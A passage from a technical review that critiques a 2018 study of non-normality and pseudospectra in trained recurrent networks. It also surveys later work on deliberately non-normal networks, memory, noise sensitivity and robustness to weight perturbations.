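In every gated layer except the MNIST one, the third number is the lowest, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. Keras and PyTorch, two common neural network libraries, both store the matrix for the candidate content third. If Sengupta and Friston listed the matrices in that order, the high numbers mostly belong to the matrices that control the gates, which don't appear in the Jacobian at the zero state. The matrix that matters most for stability at that state would then be the least non-normal of the set.

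The plots for addition and IMDB show a few eigenvalues outside the unit circle. For IMDB, Sengupta and Friston also point to contours indicating that a tiny change to the weights could make more of the matrix unstable, which they read as a sign of transient growth. They judge the contours by eye and do not compute a distance to instability or a Kreiss constant.

The 2018 study also did not test how changing a network's weights or inputs affects its output. All its evidence is therefore about matrices, and it supports the link to adversarial attacks only by citing other work.

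### Eigenvalues outside the unit circle

The first claim is true of matrices, but the network often needs an eigenvalue outside the unit circle. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained small tanh networks, mostly with 50 units, to respond to pulses on two inputs. Some had to compute a logical function such as AND, OR or XOR and hold the answer after the pulses ended. Others had to act as a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that one input sets and the other resets. Jarne trained more than 20 networks for each combination of task and type of starting matrix.

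Before training, all but a few eigenvalues lay inside or on the unit circle. After training, most had hardly moved, but a small group lay outside the circle. More than 70% of the AND and XOR networks had at least three eigenvalues outside, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. The activity stayed bounded because tanh limits it. In most of these networks, the real eigenvalue was associated with a constant level of activity that kept the output high, and the complex pair with a steady oscillation that kept the output at zero. The OR networks needed at least one eigenvalue with a real part above 1 to do the task.

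A strictly stable network forgets its inputs. To hold an answer, a network needs another state to settle in, and making the zero state unstable is a simple way to create one. The description "accurate but unstable" therefore fits a network with good memory at least as well as it fits a dangerous one.

Jarne also found that training barely changed the overall distribution of the weights. Their standard deviation changed by less than 0.5%, even though the important eigenvalues moved out of the circle. Training seems to have added a small, targeted change to a mostly random matrix, which makes it even more important to know what that matrix looked like before training.

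### Comparison with untrained weights

Sengupta and Friston don't report Henrici numbers or pseudospectra for their networks before training. A matrix of random numbers is already strongly non-normal, so without those results we can't tell how training affected the networks' non-normality.

Let W be an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n. *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2021) gives the standard results that, for large n, the eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disc and the singular values lie between 0 and 2. The spectral radius is therefore about 1 and the spectral norm about 2, whereas the two are equal for a normal matrix.

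For large n, the squared Frobenius norm of WW* − W*W is about 2n and that of W² is about n, so the Henrici number is √2, or 1.41. With spectral norms, the numerator is 3.33 and the denominator is 2.60, which gives 1.28. The Henrici number doesn't depend on scale, so the variance of the entries doesn't matter. Entries from a uniform distribution give the same limits.

The baseline for the Henrici departure is 0.71. The average squared absolute value of a point in the unit disc is 1/2, so the eigenvalues account for half of the squared Frobenius norm and the departure is √(1/2). *Numerical range for random matrices* (2013) uses the same quantity before scaling. The departure varies little between random matrices. A limit theorem in *Symmetries of the Quaternionic Ginibre Ensemble* (2018) implies that for a complex Gaussian matrix with n = 100, the part of the squared norm that the eigenvalues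 don't account for is about 49.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The 2018 values look less alarming when compared with these baselines, but 22 of the 26 in the table are still above both versions of the Henrici baseline, some by a factor of four. If the weights started as independent random numbers, training probably raised most of the values. Of the other four values, three (0.8, 0.9 and 1.2) are below both versions of the baseline and one (1.3) is below only one. Two of the three matrices in the IMDB GRU are less non-normal by this measure than matrices of random numbers would be.

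Sengupta and Friston say only that the weights were "randomly initialized", so the initial distribution is uncertain. Some libraries start recurrent weights from a random orthogonal matrix, which is normal and has a Henrici number of 0. If these networks started that way, training produced all the non-normality in the table, including the low values.

Even a large increase in the Henrici number wouldn't show that a network had become fragile. A rank-one matrix W = a·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors at an angle θ, has a Henrici number of tan θ in the spectral norm. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.09, so the Henrici number is around 11, well above anything in the table. Yet if a = 0.5, the spectral norm of W is also 0.5, and no weight change of norm below 0.5 can make the matrix unstable. Gradient descent updates are sums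 of such rank-one matrices, so a few large ones could produce Henrici numbers like 4 or 5 without making the network fragile.

The MNIST GRU also fits the paper's argument poorly because it hardly learned its task. It has the three highest Henrici numbers, apart from a 5 and a 4.8 on addition, but success at recognizing digits can't be what made its matrices so non-normal, and the network isn't an example of high accuracy hiding fragility.

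The contour plots also need a baseline. Multiplying the same Gaussian matrix by 0.9 gives a matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 0.9. A normal matrix with those eigenvalues would have a distance to instability of 0.1. For the random matrix, the formula for the smallest singular value of zI − W in the limit of large n gives about 0.034, so its contour for ε = 0.05 crosses the unit circle before any training. Contours outside the circle in a plot of a trained matrix are therefore evidence about training only if they are further out than those of the random matrix.

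Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, made the before-and-after comparison that is missing from the 2018 study. Their networks were simple recurrent networks that started from either a multiple of the identity or a multiple of a random orthogonal matrix. Both are normal, so any non-normality at the end came from training. They measured the Henrici departure without dividing by the Frobenius norm:

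| Task | Units | After starting from the identity | After starting from an orthogonal matrix | Random Gaussian matrix of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers in a sequence of 750 steps | 100 | 2.33 ± 1.02 | 2.74 ± 0.07 | about 7.1 |
| MNIST, one pixel at a time in scrambled order | 25 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 2.72 ± 0.08 | about 3.5 |

The ± figures are standard errors over the networks that learned their task, and the last column is calculated from the baseline above. All of these networks became non-normal, which supports the second claim of the 2018 study, but they ended up less non-normal than an untrained Gaussian matrix. Someone who started from Gaussian weights and measured non-normality only after training could easily attribute the initial non-normality to training.

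How non-normal a matrix becomes during training seems to depend on the task. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, trained a network that could adjust the normal and non-normal parts of its recurrent matrix separately. The learned weights were nearly normal on tasks that suit orthogonal networks and non-normal on tasks that needed richer processing.

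So training makes matrices non-normal when they start out normal. But the 2018 study doesn't show that training makes them fragile, because it doesn't compare them with the matrices before training or measure how a weight change affects the network.

### Spectral normalization

The third claim concerns spectral normalization, a popular remedy for instability that divides W by an estimate of its size at the end of each training epoch. Sengupta and Friston report that this brought the eigenvalues back inside the unit disc, but that a tiny perturbation then changed the plot much more than before. They conclude that the normalization restored stability but made the network lose robustness.

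Everything depends on what one divides by. Their text describes finding the dominant eigenvalue by the power method, which multiplies a vector by W again and again until it lines up with the dominant eigenvector. The algorithm they print does something else:

1. Draw a random vector u.
2. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. Call the result v.
3. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1. This is the new u.
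4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then divide W by s = uᵀWv.

This iteration alternates between Wᵀ and W, so it is the power method for WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of W. The number s therefore approaches the spectral norm, not the spectral radius. It approaches from below because s is the length of Wv, since u is Wv rescaled to length 1, and multiplying a vector of length 1 by W cannot make it longer than ‖W‖.

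Sengupta and Friston used a single round. For a large Gaussian matrix with variance 1/n, one round from a random start gives s ≈ 1.41, although the spectral norm is 2. Two rounds give 1.67 and ten give 1.93. Dividing by these numbers has the following effect, again in the limit of large n:

| | Spectral radius | Spectral norm | Distance to instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 1 | 2 | 0 |
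| Divided by the one-round estimate | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| Divided by the true spectral norm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |

Normalization makes this matrix more stable and more robust to weight changes of a given size, and a better estimate of the norm improves both. The same happens to the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), because normalization divides it by its spectral norm, which is about 10.

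Normalization makes some matrices less stable. The algorithm divides by s even when s is below 1, which enlarges small matrices. It turns 0.5 times the identity, which is 0.5 away from instability, into the identity, which is on the boundary. A single round can also miss a lone large eigenvalue. For a 100 × 100 diagonal matrix with one entry of 1.5 and 99 entries of 0.5, a typical random u has only about 1% of its squared length along the axis of the 1.5 entry. One round therefore gives s ≈ 0.65, and dividing by it raises the spectral radius from 1.5 to about 2.3. More rounds would fix this because s would approach 1.5. A trained matrix with a few eigenvalues outside a large random cloud is a little like this example, so one round is a risky choice. However, Sengupta and Friston say that using more rounds did not substantially change their contours.

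### Why normalized matrices can look brittle

The scale of the plots is probably part of the answer. By the scaling rule for pseudospectra, when a matrix is divided by s, its new contour for ε is the old contour for sε, shrunk by a factor of s. If s is above 1, a fixed ε is a larger change relative to the matrix than it was before.

The eigenvalues of the Gaussian matrix fill a disc of radius 1, and the contour for ε = 0.1 is a circle of radius 1.22 around them. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm of 2 shrinks the disc to a radius of 0.5 and the contour to a radius of 0.68. This moves the contour from outside the unit circle to well inside it, but the matrix looks more brittle in the second plot because the contour extends 36% beyond the eigenvalues instead of 22%.

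As with rescaled ReLU units, errors of a fixed absolute size do more damage to smaller weights, though proportional errors do not. This loss of robustness is real, but it would affect any matrix that is scaled down, whether or not it is normal.

Accurate normalization cannot make the matrix more likely to become unstable than other matrices at the edge of stability. With ‖W‖ at most 1, a change of norm ε cannot push any eigenvalue's magnitude beyond 1 + ε. For every matrix with an eigenvalue on the unit circle, including the most robust normal one, some change of that size moves an eigenvalue at least that far. All powers of W also have norm at most 1, so there is no transient growth.

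These bounds apply even though the matrix was normalized during training, because they don't depend on how it was produced. The network kept learning between divisions, so the final matrix is not just a scaled-down copy of the unconstrained one. Gradient descent may have rearranged the weights in ways that spread the pseudospectrum inside the disc, and the scaling rule doesn't exclude this. The norms of the matrices would help separate the effect of scaling from that of rearrangement, but the paper doesn't report them. It also doesn't report the accuracy of the normalized networks, so a reader can't tell whether they still worked.

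Alternatively, the code may have differed from the printed algorithm and divided by the spectral radius, as the text suggests. The third claim would then be right, but simply because dividing by the spectral radius puts the largest eigenvalue exactly on the unit circle, where an arbitrarily small change can push it out. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, this division gives the rows (1, 20) and (0, 1), and the contour for ε = 0.1 reaches 2.42, outside the unit circle. Dividing by the spectral norm gives a contour that reaches 0.38, inside it, so confusing the two quantities reverses the result for this matrix.

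The evidence on changes to the input also weighs against the claim. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) studies controllers that have to cope with altered camera images, and examines how much the recurrent weights magnify an error that has entered the hidden state. It notes that the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices is a simple upper bound on a network's sensitivity to its input. Lowering the norm of W lowers that bound. The bound is crude, so this doesn't prove that normalized networks resist attacks better, but it gives no reason to expect that they do worse.

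A more plausible drawback of spectral normalization is that it limits memory. Kerg and colleagues point out that a non-normal matrix whose eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle must have a spectral norm above 1. If the norm is capped at 1, a non-normal matrix must therefore have some eigenvalues inside the circle, and some of its signals fade. This is consistent with Miller and Hardt's LSTM, which predicted text worse once they forced it to be stable.

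### Errors in the linear algebra

Several general statements in the paper are false, and two-by-two examples are enough to show it.

The most consequential error is the claim that spectral instability implies non-normality. The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 is normal and has an eigenvalue well outside the unit circle. Its Henrici number is 0, so a large Henrici number is not a necessary condition for detecting spectral instability, contrary to the caption of the Henrici table. A reader who believed the caption might conclude from a low number that a matrix is safe.

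The paper also calls every matrix that is not normal "defective", but many non-normal matrices have a full set of eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) has independent eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it is not defective. It is also not normal, because those eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. The abstract correctly says that the trained matrices may or may not be diagonalizable.

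In its version of the Kreiss theorem, the paper describes the exponent of W as the number of layers, and it later refers to transient growth "in few layers". This wording is fine if we think of a recurrent network as a very deep network with one layer per time step. It doesn't apply to stacked layers, like the two in the addition networks, because they have different matrices, and passing data upward doesn't raise either matrix to a power.

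These slips affect the conclusions that Sengupta and Friston draw from the Henrici numbers, which were already the weaker half of the evidence, but not the definition of the pseudospectrum or the contours.

### What holds up, and the two open problems

The paper is right to distinguish between accuracy, stability and robustness to weight changes, since a test score measures only accuracy. It was reasonable to say in 2018 that work on recurrent networks had concentrated on controlling gradients and had neglected the effects of small weight changes. The addition networks fairly illustrate part of this distinction, since they were almost perfectly accurate and nobody could have guessed their eigenvalues from their scores.

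Researchers could repeat the study with little more effort. They would save the weights before training, compute the distance to instability before and after training, and add noise to the weights to measure how much accuracy drops. For a 128-unit network, computing the smallest singular value at 1,000 points on the unit circle takes a few seconds.

Sengupta and Friston end with two open problems. The first is to design a training algorithm that guarantees stability while improving both accuracy and robustness, with robustness measured by the pseudospectrum. They warn that the spectral radius is hard to optimize because it is neither convex nor smooth. The 2 × 2 example illustrates the lack of smoothness, since its eigenvalues move with the square root of a weight change and so have infinite slope where the change is zero. They suggest borrowing H∞ methods from control theory, which is a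 good suggestion because lowering the H∞ norm of a linear network's recurrent part raises its distance to instability.

Later work near this problem has mostly used simpler quantities. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) describes a family of models that are stable for every setting of their parameters, so ordinary gradient descent cannot make them unstable. The models can also limit how strongly the output responds to the input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss when the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix exceeds 1. Below 1 the penalty has a much gentler slope, so it barely lowers the norm further and reduces accuracy only slightly. This avoids the fault of the 2018 algorithm, which rescales every matrix even when this is unnecessary. Both approaches offer guarantees about the nonlinear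 network, which a pseudospectrum of W alone does not. But they guarantee robustness to changes in the input, so neither solves the problem as Sengupta and Friston posed it.

A conference abstract in Hamlet Physics (2024) is closer to the original idea. It analyzes how the pseudospectrum affects the stability of echo state networks, which are recurrent networks that usually keep their random recurrent weights and train only the output. The motivation is partly numerical, since an evolutionary algorithm that designs such networks has to compute the spectral radius repeatedly, and these eigenvalue computations can be slow and unstable.

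The second open problem is whether variational networks could remove the conflict between stability and robustness. Variational methods learn a probability distribution over hidden causes, and sometimes over the weights, instead of single best values. Sengupta and Friston argue heuristically that such networks settle into a state where their eigenvalues approach the unit circle from inside, so memories fade slowly while the network remains stable.

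This argument has a limit unrelated to non-normality. Zucchet and Orvieto showed with a single linear unit that a longer memory brings greater sensitivity to weight changes. Approaching the circle from inside therefore lengthens the memory but reduces the safety margin, whatever the training method.

A better reason to try variational networks may be that they are trained on perturbed weights. Training draws the weights at random from a distribution and favors settings that work for most draws. This would make the output robust to random weight changes, which is closer to what a user needs than a small pseudospectrum, though it does not protect against the worst case.

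## Experiments on recurrent networks built to be non-normal

Sengupta and Friston treated non-normality as a fault that training introduces. Other researchers have built it into recurrent networks on purpose, because transient growth can help a network remember its inputs. These networks have wide pseudospectra, so they are a good test of whether a wide pseudospectrum is a defect.

### Memory in a noisy linear network

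The usual reason for building such networks is a theorem about memory. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, asked how much the state of a linear network reveals about its past inputs when noise disturbs every unit at every step. The network follows

x_t = Wx_{t−1} + v s_t + noise

where the signal s_t is a single number and the vector v of input weights has length 1. They measured memory by Fisher information, which is large if a small change in a past signal noticeably changes the probabilities of the current states. When the noise has variance 1 in every unit, the information about the signal from k steps ago is

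J(k) = (Wᵏv)* C⁻¹ (Wᵏv)

where C is the covariance matrix of the accumulated noise. Wᵏv is what remains of a signal of size 1 after k steps, so J(k) is a signal-to-noise ratio. Its sum over all k is the network's total memory.

Total memory is exactly 1 for every stable normal matrix, however many units the network has. Each eigenvector of such a matrix can be treated as a separate unit. In a unit with eigenvalue λ, the squared size of a signal is multiplied by |λ|²ᵏ over k steps, while the noise builds up to a variance of 1 + |λ|² + |λ|⁴ + … = 1/(1 − |λ|²). The signal-to-noise ratio after k steps is therefore |λ|²ᵏ(1 − |λ|²) times the unit's squared input weight. Summing over all k leaves only the squared input weight, and these squared weights add up to 1 across the units. A slowly decaying unit keeps the signal longer but also keeps more old noise, so its total memory doesn't depend on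 how fast it decays.

A non-normal network of N units can have a total memory of up to N. The simplest design whose memory is proportional to N is a chain, in which the signal enters unit 1 and each unit passes its activity to the next with weight α. The signal from k steps ago is then in unit k + 1, with size αᵏ and no other signal mixed in. The noise in that unit has variance 1 + α² + … + α²ᵏ, because noise enters at every unit along the way and is multiplied by α at each later step. If α is above 1, J(k) stays above 1 − 1/α² until the signal leaves the chain, so total memory is proportional to N. According to Ganguli's lecture slides, *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, total memory grows only like log N when α = 1 and stays bounded when α is smaller.

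Kerg and colleagues computed the total memory of chains with 100 units. The last two columns of this table follow from the formulas for a matrix of this shape.

| Weight α | Total memory | Largest norm of any power | Distance to instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 1.00 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 1.05 | 12.1 | 125 | 0.0007 |

The chain with the best memory is extremely close to instability, even though all three chains have only zero eigenvalues and so are about as stable as possible by that measure. Adding a weight of 0.008 from the last unit back to the first closes the chain into a loop. A signal that has grown 125-fold along the chain then returns to the first unit at its original size, so it circulates forever. The smallest destabilizing change is about a tenth the size of this weight because it acts on several units at each end.

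A wide pseudospectrum can come with good memory but doesn't guarantee it. If the signal enters the last unit of the same chain instead of the first, it's gone after one step, and total memory falls from 12.1 to about 0.000006.

The theorem also assumes that activity can grow without limit. Ganguli and colleagues showed that if units saturate, total memory can't exceed about √N. To reach that limit, each layer of the chain needs more units than the last, which spreads the growing signal over more of them. Ganguli's slides describe a version with 135 layers and about 9,000 units, whose memory lasts 135 steps. *Echo State Networks with Self-Normalizing Activations on the Hyper-Sphere* instead divides the state by its length after every step. The state then can't grow without limit, and past inputs still affect it through powers of W.

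The result also depends on noise. Ganguli's slides show that with almost no noise and mostly zero inputs, a random orthogonal network, which is normal, can store past inputs over more time steps than it has units. Many standard machine learning tasks have no added noise, so the theorem alone doesn't predict which matrix will do best on them.

### Chains as starting weights

In 2019, Orhan and Pitkow tested whether chains also help networks that learn. They trained simple recurrent networks from four kinds of initial weight matrix: a multiple of the identity, a multiple of a random orthogonal matrix, a chain, and a chain with weak feedback from each unit to the one before. Training could change every weight.

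Besides the adding and scrambled MNIST tasks, Orhan and Pitkow used a copy task, in which the network receives ten numbers at the start of a 500-step sequence and has to reproduce them at the end. For each task, they tried 11 learning rates and 6 random seeds, with 7 scales for each non-normal initial matrix and 9 for each normal one. This makes 462 runs for each non-normal matrix and 594 for each normal one. They counted a run as successful if its validation loss fell below half that of a random baseline.

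On the copy task, none of the runs that started from normal matrices succeeded, compared with 46 of the 462 that started from the chain and 11 of the 462 that started from the chain with feedback. The plain chain also had the most successful runs on the other tasks, even though more runs started from normal matrices.

This is good evidence that a chain is a better starting point, although 90% of the chain runs also failed. Ordinary training from a normal start failed, but that doesn't mean a normal matrix can't do the task. Orhan and Pitkow note that an earlier network, whose matrix stayed unitary (and therefore normal) throughout training, learned the same 500-step task quickly with 128 units.

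Orhan and Pitkow argue that a chain helps even without added noise because the nonlinearity has a similar effect to noise. In a network that starts from the identity, each new input is added to the old ones and the nonlinearity distorts the mixture, whereas a chain keeps inputs from different times in different units. They tested this on untrained 100-unit networks, using a linear formula to recover an input from about 100 steps earlier. Without noise, recovery was better from the chain than from an orthogonal network for all three nonlinearities they tried.

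The gains were much smaller on real text. When the networks predicted words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the test loss was 6.51 for both chain initializations and 6.55 or 6.56 for the normal ones. A three-layer LSTM had a lower loss of 5.88. Initializing the LSTM's matrices as chains made almost no difference, perhaps because its gates already protect its memory.

Training can also create chains in networks that start from normal matrices. Orhan and Pitkow sent a single pulse into such networks after training and sorted the units by when their activity peaked. Connections from earlier units to later ones were stronger on average than those in the other direction, a pattern that was absent or much weaker before training. In trained LSTMs, only the candidate content matrix had this pattern, while the gate matrices had a different one.

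At least part of the non-normality that appeared in these networks was a structure that carries information forward in time. A rise in the Henrici departure alone cannot distinguish this structure from damage, so it is not enough to show that training makes networks fragile.

### A network with separate normal and non-normal parts

Kerg and colleagues gave their network direct control over its non-normality. They wrote the recurrent matrix as

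W = P(Λ + T)Pᵀ

where P is orthogonal, Λ consists of 2 × 2 rotation blocks, each multiplied by a number γ, and T has entries only below those blocks. This is the real version of the Schur factorization used to compute pseudospectra. The eigenvalues depend only on Λ and have absolute value γ. If every γ is 1 and T is zero, W is orthogonal. Training could adjust all the parts, with a penalty that kept each γ close to 1.

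They compared this network with orthogonal ones on three tasks:

| Task | Result | T after training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying after a delay of 200 steps | As good as orthogonal networks | Practically zero |
| Scrambled MNIST, pixel by pixel | As good as orthogonal networks | Small but not zero |
| Predicting characters in the Penn Treebank | Better than orthogonal networks | Large, with a chain |

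Training kept the matrix fully normal only on the copy task, where an orthogonal matrix is already an optimal solution. On the text, the network with 1,024 units reached 1.47 bits per character, compared with 1.51 for the best orthogonal network. Some of that gap comes from T's extra parameters; with the number of parameters matched, the figures were 1.47 and 1.49. An LSTM with 1,024 units reached 1.37.

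The eigenvalues in the text task settled at an average absolute value of about 0.958. Kerg and colleagues also tried fixing their absolute values at 1. The best score improved slightly to 1.46, but one of five runs failed to converge with training sequences of 150 characters, and two of five failed with 300. When T isn't zero, powers of W can grow even with every eigenvalue on the unit circle. For example, the kth power of the matrix with rows (1, x) and (0, 1) has kx in its upper right corner. This growth is far slower than exponential, but it was apparently enough to keep some runs from converging.

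In this design, a training step that changes only T can't move any eigenvalue, however wide the pseudospectrum is. Similarly, changing the 10 in the running example, with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), doesn't move that matrix's eigenvalues. But once someone multiplies the parts together and stores W as an ordinary matrix, an error in a stored weight can move the eigenvalues.

### The price in noise

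Qian and Pehlevan worked out how large the weights and activity must be in a network that relies on transient growth. Their linear network runs in continuous time, and a unit without recurrent input decays at rate 1. The network receives a pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. Many networks can do this, so they searched for those that do it with the smallest weights or with the least activity.

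If only the weights matter, the best matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which approaches 1 from below for any delay of at least 1. The network holds the memory in one persistent pattern of activity, and the matrix is symmetric and therefore normal. If only activity matters, the best networks keep the signal tiny during the delay and amplify it just before the output. Their matrices look like chains with some feedback, and these networks were the most sensitive to noise of all those Qian and Pehlevan optimized.

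The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let x(t) be the state after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) be the vector of sensitivities of the final output to a small push on each unit at time t. In a linear network, the inner product of q(t) and x(t) is the final output, so it equals 1 throughout the delay. If the activity is small, the sensitivity has to be large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

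where E_x is the squared length of the state added up over time and E_q is the same sum for the sensitivity. E_q is also the long-run variance of the output when every unit receives independent noise of unit strength.

A normal network can't get E_x below τ, because its activity never grows and must still produce an output of 1 at the end. Getting below τ requires transient growth.

Two small networks make the price concrete. For a delay of 10, take a single unit with a weight of 0.9 onto itself and a chain of ten units with forward weights of 2. Choose the input weights so that both networks output exactly 1 at the right time. The formulas then give:

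| | Single unit | Ten-unit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity E_x | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Standard deviation of the output noise, √E_q | 2.2 | 182 |
| Distance to instability | 0.1 | 0.0015 |

The chain uses less than a quarter of the activity, but its output is about 80 times as noisy.

This result seems to contradict Ganguli and colleagues, who found that chains resist noise well, but the input weights explain the difference. The chain in the table keeps its activity low by using an input weight of only 0.016 for the signal, while noise enters at full strength. If both networks have an input weight of 1 instead, the chain's output is 64 with noise of 182 and the single unit's is 0.37 with noise of 2.2, which gives the chain about twice the signal-to-noise ratio. Non-normality can therefore make a memory more robust to noise or much less robust, depending on the input weights.

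A plain chain is also inefficient. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized noise sensitivity along with activity, and barely penalized large weights, the best networks came close to the bound E_x E_q = τ². At their penalty of 0.01 and a delay of 10, that means an activity of about 1 and output noise of about 10. The ten-unit chain has higher activity and more output noise.

Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion by optimizing the signal-to-noise ratio. In their chains, improving this ratio required activity that grew exponentially with the number of units. Their optimized networks, which combined a feedforward sequence with rotations, handled noise better than chains and needed less activity than persistent networks. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete, partly because the networks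 were linear and built for specific memory tasks.

The trade-off between activity and noise also appeared in Qian and Pehlevan's tanh networks, although the exact bound does not hold there. Networks with small weights stored the stimulus in stable fixed points. When activity was penalized heavily enough, the fixed points disappeared and the networks relied on carefully timed transients, which were more sensitive to noise. In a separate model of mouse motor cortex, networks could hold a choice through a longer delay than usual only if they were trained with noise.

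Qian and Pehlevan plotted pseudospectra of their optimized linear networks at ε = 0.03. In their continuous-time setup, a network becomes unstable when an eigenvalue of W has a real part above 1. For the ideal small-weight solution, the contour reaches about 1.03, crossing that line only because the eigenvalue is almost at 1. For the ten-unit chain above, the contour at the same ε reaches about 1.4, although all the eigenvalues are 0. Both networks can therefore become unstable after a change of norm 0.03, but only the chain has strong transient growth, so one has to check how far the contour extends past the line, not just whether it crosses.

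### Widening the pseudospectrum on purpose

*DAGGER* (Ferguson, 2026) introduced an algorithm that makes an existing network amplify more without adding connections or changing their signs. It orders the units so that most of the connection weight points forward, then gives the largest weights to the connections that jump furthest forward. A parameter β can also make large weights larger and small ones smaller. Finally, the algorithm rescales the connections between units so that the largest real part of any eigenvalue is −0.03. The resulting network contains many overlapping, hidden feedforward chains.

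Ferguson compared pseudospectra at ε = 0.1 for versions of one 80-unit network. The largest real part of the eigenvalues was the same in all versions. This table shows the pseudospectral abscissa, the furthest the pseudospectrum reaches to the right. The first row is calculated for comparison.

| Matrix | Pseudospectral abscissa at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Any normal matrix with the same largest real part | 0.07 |
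| Original matrix, only rescaled | 0.18 |
| Stability-optimized circuit | 0.27 |
| DAGGER, β = 0 | 0.46 |
| DAGGER, β = 3 | 0.83 |

The stability-optimized circuit comes from an older neuroscience method, which Ferguson adapted to keep the same connections. The method searches through many small changes to the weights.

Dividing these numbers by ε gives a lower bound on transient growth, so some disturbance in the last network must grow at least 8.3-fold. Actual growth may exceed the bound by an unknown amount, and a ranking at one ε can mislead. On ten networks with 200 units, the stability-optimized circuits had an average peak growth of about 26, compared with about 7 for DAGGER at β = 0, which reverses the order in the table. The networks were different, so this isn't a strict comparison, but a matrix can easily have a modest pseudospectrum at ε = 0.1 and a very wide one, relative to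 ε, at smaller values. The Kreiss constant avoids this problem by using the ε that gives the largest lower bound.

Ferguson also tested whether the amplification helps distinguish a weak input signal from noise, based on the network's peak response. With β = 6, the network separated the two perfectly at a signal strength of 0.03, about a tenth of what the competing methods needed. But the signal always entered in the direction the network amplifies most, while the noise was spread over all directions. This setup favors strong amplifiers, and a signal in another direction would benefit less.

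### The missing test of changed weights

A wide pseudospectrum is therefore not a defect in itself, at least when it comes from a structure that the network uses. But the noise in these experiments affected only the inputs or the activity of the units. None of the experiments measured how much worse a finished network performed after a slight change to its weights, so they don't show whether the structure that improves memory also makes a network less robust to such changes.

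Suppose every entry in the matrix of the 100-unit chain with forward weights of 1.05, including the zeros, receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The change has a norm of about 0.02, nearly 30 times the chain's distance to instability, and will usually make the chain unstable. A normal network with a spectral radius of 0.95 would stay stable under the same noise, because its distance to instability is 0.05.

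If the noise can't create the missing connections, it changes only the 99 forward weights. The eigenvalues then stay at zero, and the signal arrives at the end of the chain about 1% too large or too small. The networks that Orhan and Pitkow trained are dense, so they don't have this protection.

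## Experiments that measured robustness directly

Researchers have measured how much damage weight changes cause in other kinds of networks. They have also changed the inputs to neural ODEs and state-space models, which are closely related to recurrent networks but have matrices that are easier to analyze.

### Random and chosen weight changes

In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) tested VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The network labeled 91% of the test images correctly. They treated all its weights as one long vector and added random vectors of length 1, which left the accuracy between 88% and 91%. Adding a deliberately chosen vector of about the same length cut the accuracy to 13%, barely better than guessing, and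 the network labeled most images as automobiles.

A smaller network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units behaved similarly on MNIST. Its accuracy was 98% before any change, 97.2 to 97.6% after changes in 1,000 random directions, and 70% after a change in a chosen direction. It has about 267,000 weights, so adding a vector of length 1 typically changes each weight by only about 0.002.

A small weight change u changes the network's output by about Ju, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The squared size of the output change is therefore about uᵀJᵀJu. Raghavan and colleagues average JᵀJ over many inputs and compute the eigenvectors of the result. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most damaging direction. For a random u of length 1, the expected squared change is only the average of all the eigenvalues. In VGG-11, fewer than one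 direction in 10,000 had an eigenvalue above 0.001, so a random change lies almost entirely outside the damaging directions.

A pseudospectrum would have predicted neither result. VGG-11 is a feedforward network, so the eigenvalues of its layers are irrelevant to its robustness, whereas the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are relevant because they measure changes in the output. Both methods do show that the worst change of a given size can be far more harmful than a typical one.

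The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, because large changes can also leave accuracy intact. Deleting about 60% of the units in any one layer of VGG-11 did not reduce its accuracy, although this is almost certainly a much larger change than a vector of length 1.

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) provides worst-case theory for such experiments by bounding how much a weight change of limited norm can reduce the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The bounds cover changes to one layer, several layers or all layers, and the paper uses them to derive a loss function for training more robust networks. Like JᵀJ, the margin concerns the network's output directly.

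Robustness also depends on how a model stores its weights. In Feng and colleagues' 2025 experiments on Mamba, noise on the recurrent matrix did little harm, perhaps partly because that matrix is diagonal and the model computes each decay rate as an exponential. An exponential is always positive, so noise in the stored numbers can make a memory fade faster or slower but can't make it grow. An ordinary pseudospectrum of the resulting matrix would include unstable eigenvalues that this noise can't produce.

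### Neural ODEs and the logarithmic norm

De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, changed weights for the opposite purpose, to make a network less sensitive to its input. A neural ODE is a network whose state follows a differential equation, here

dx/dt = σ(Ax + b)

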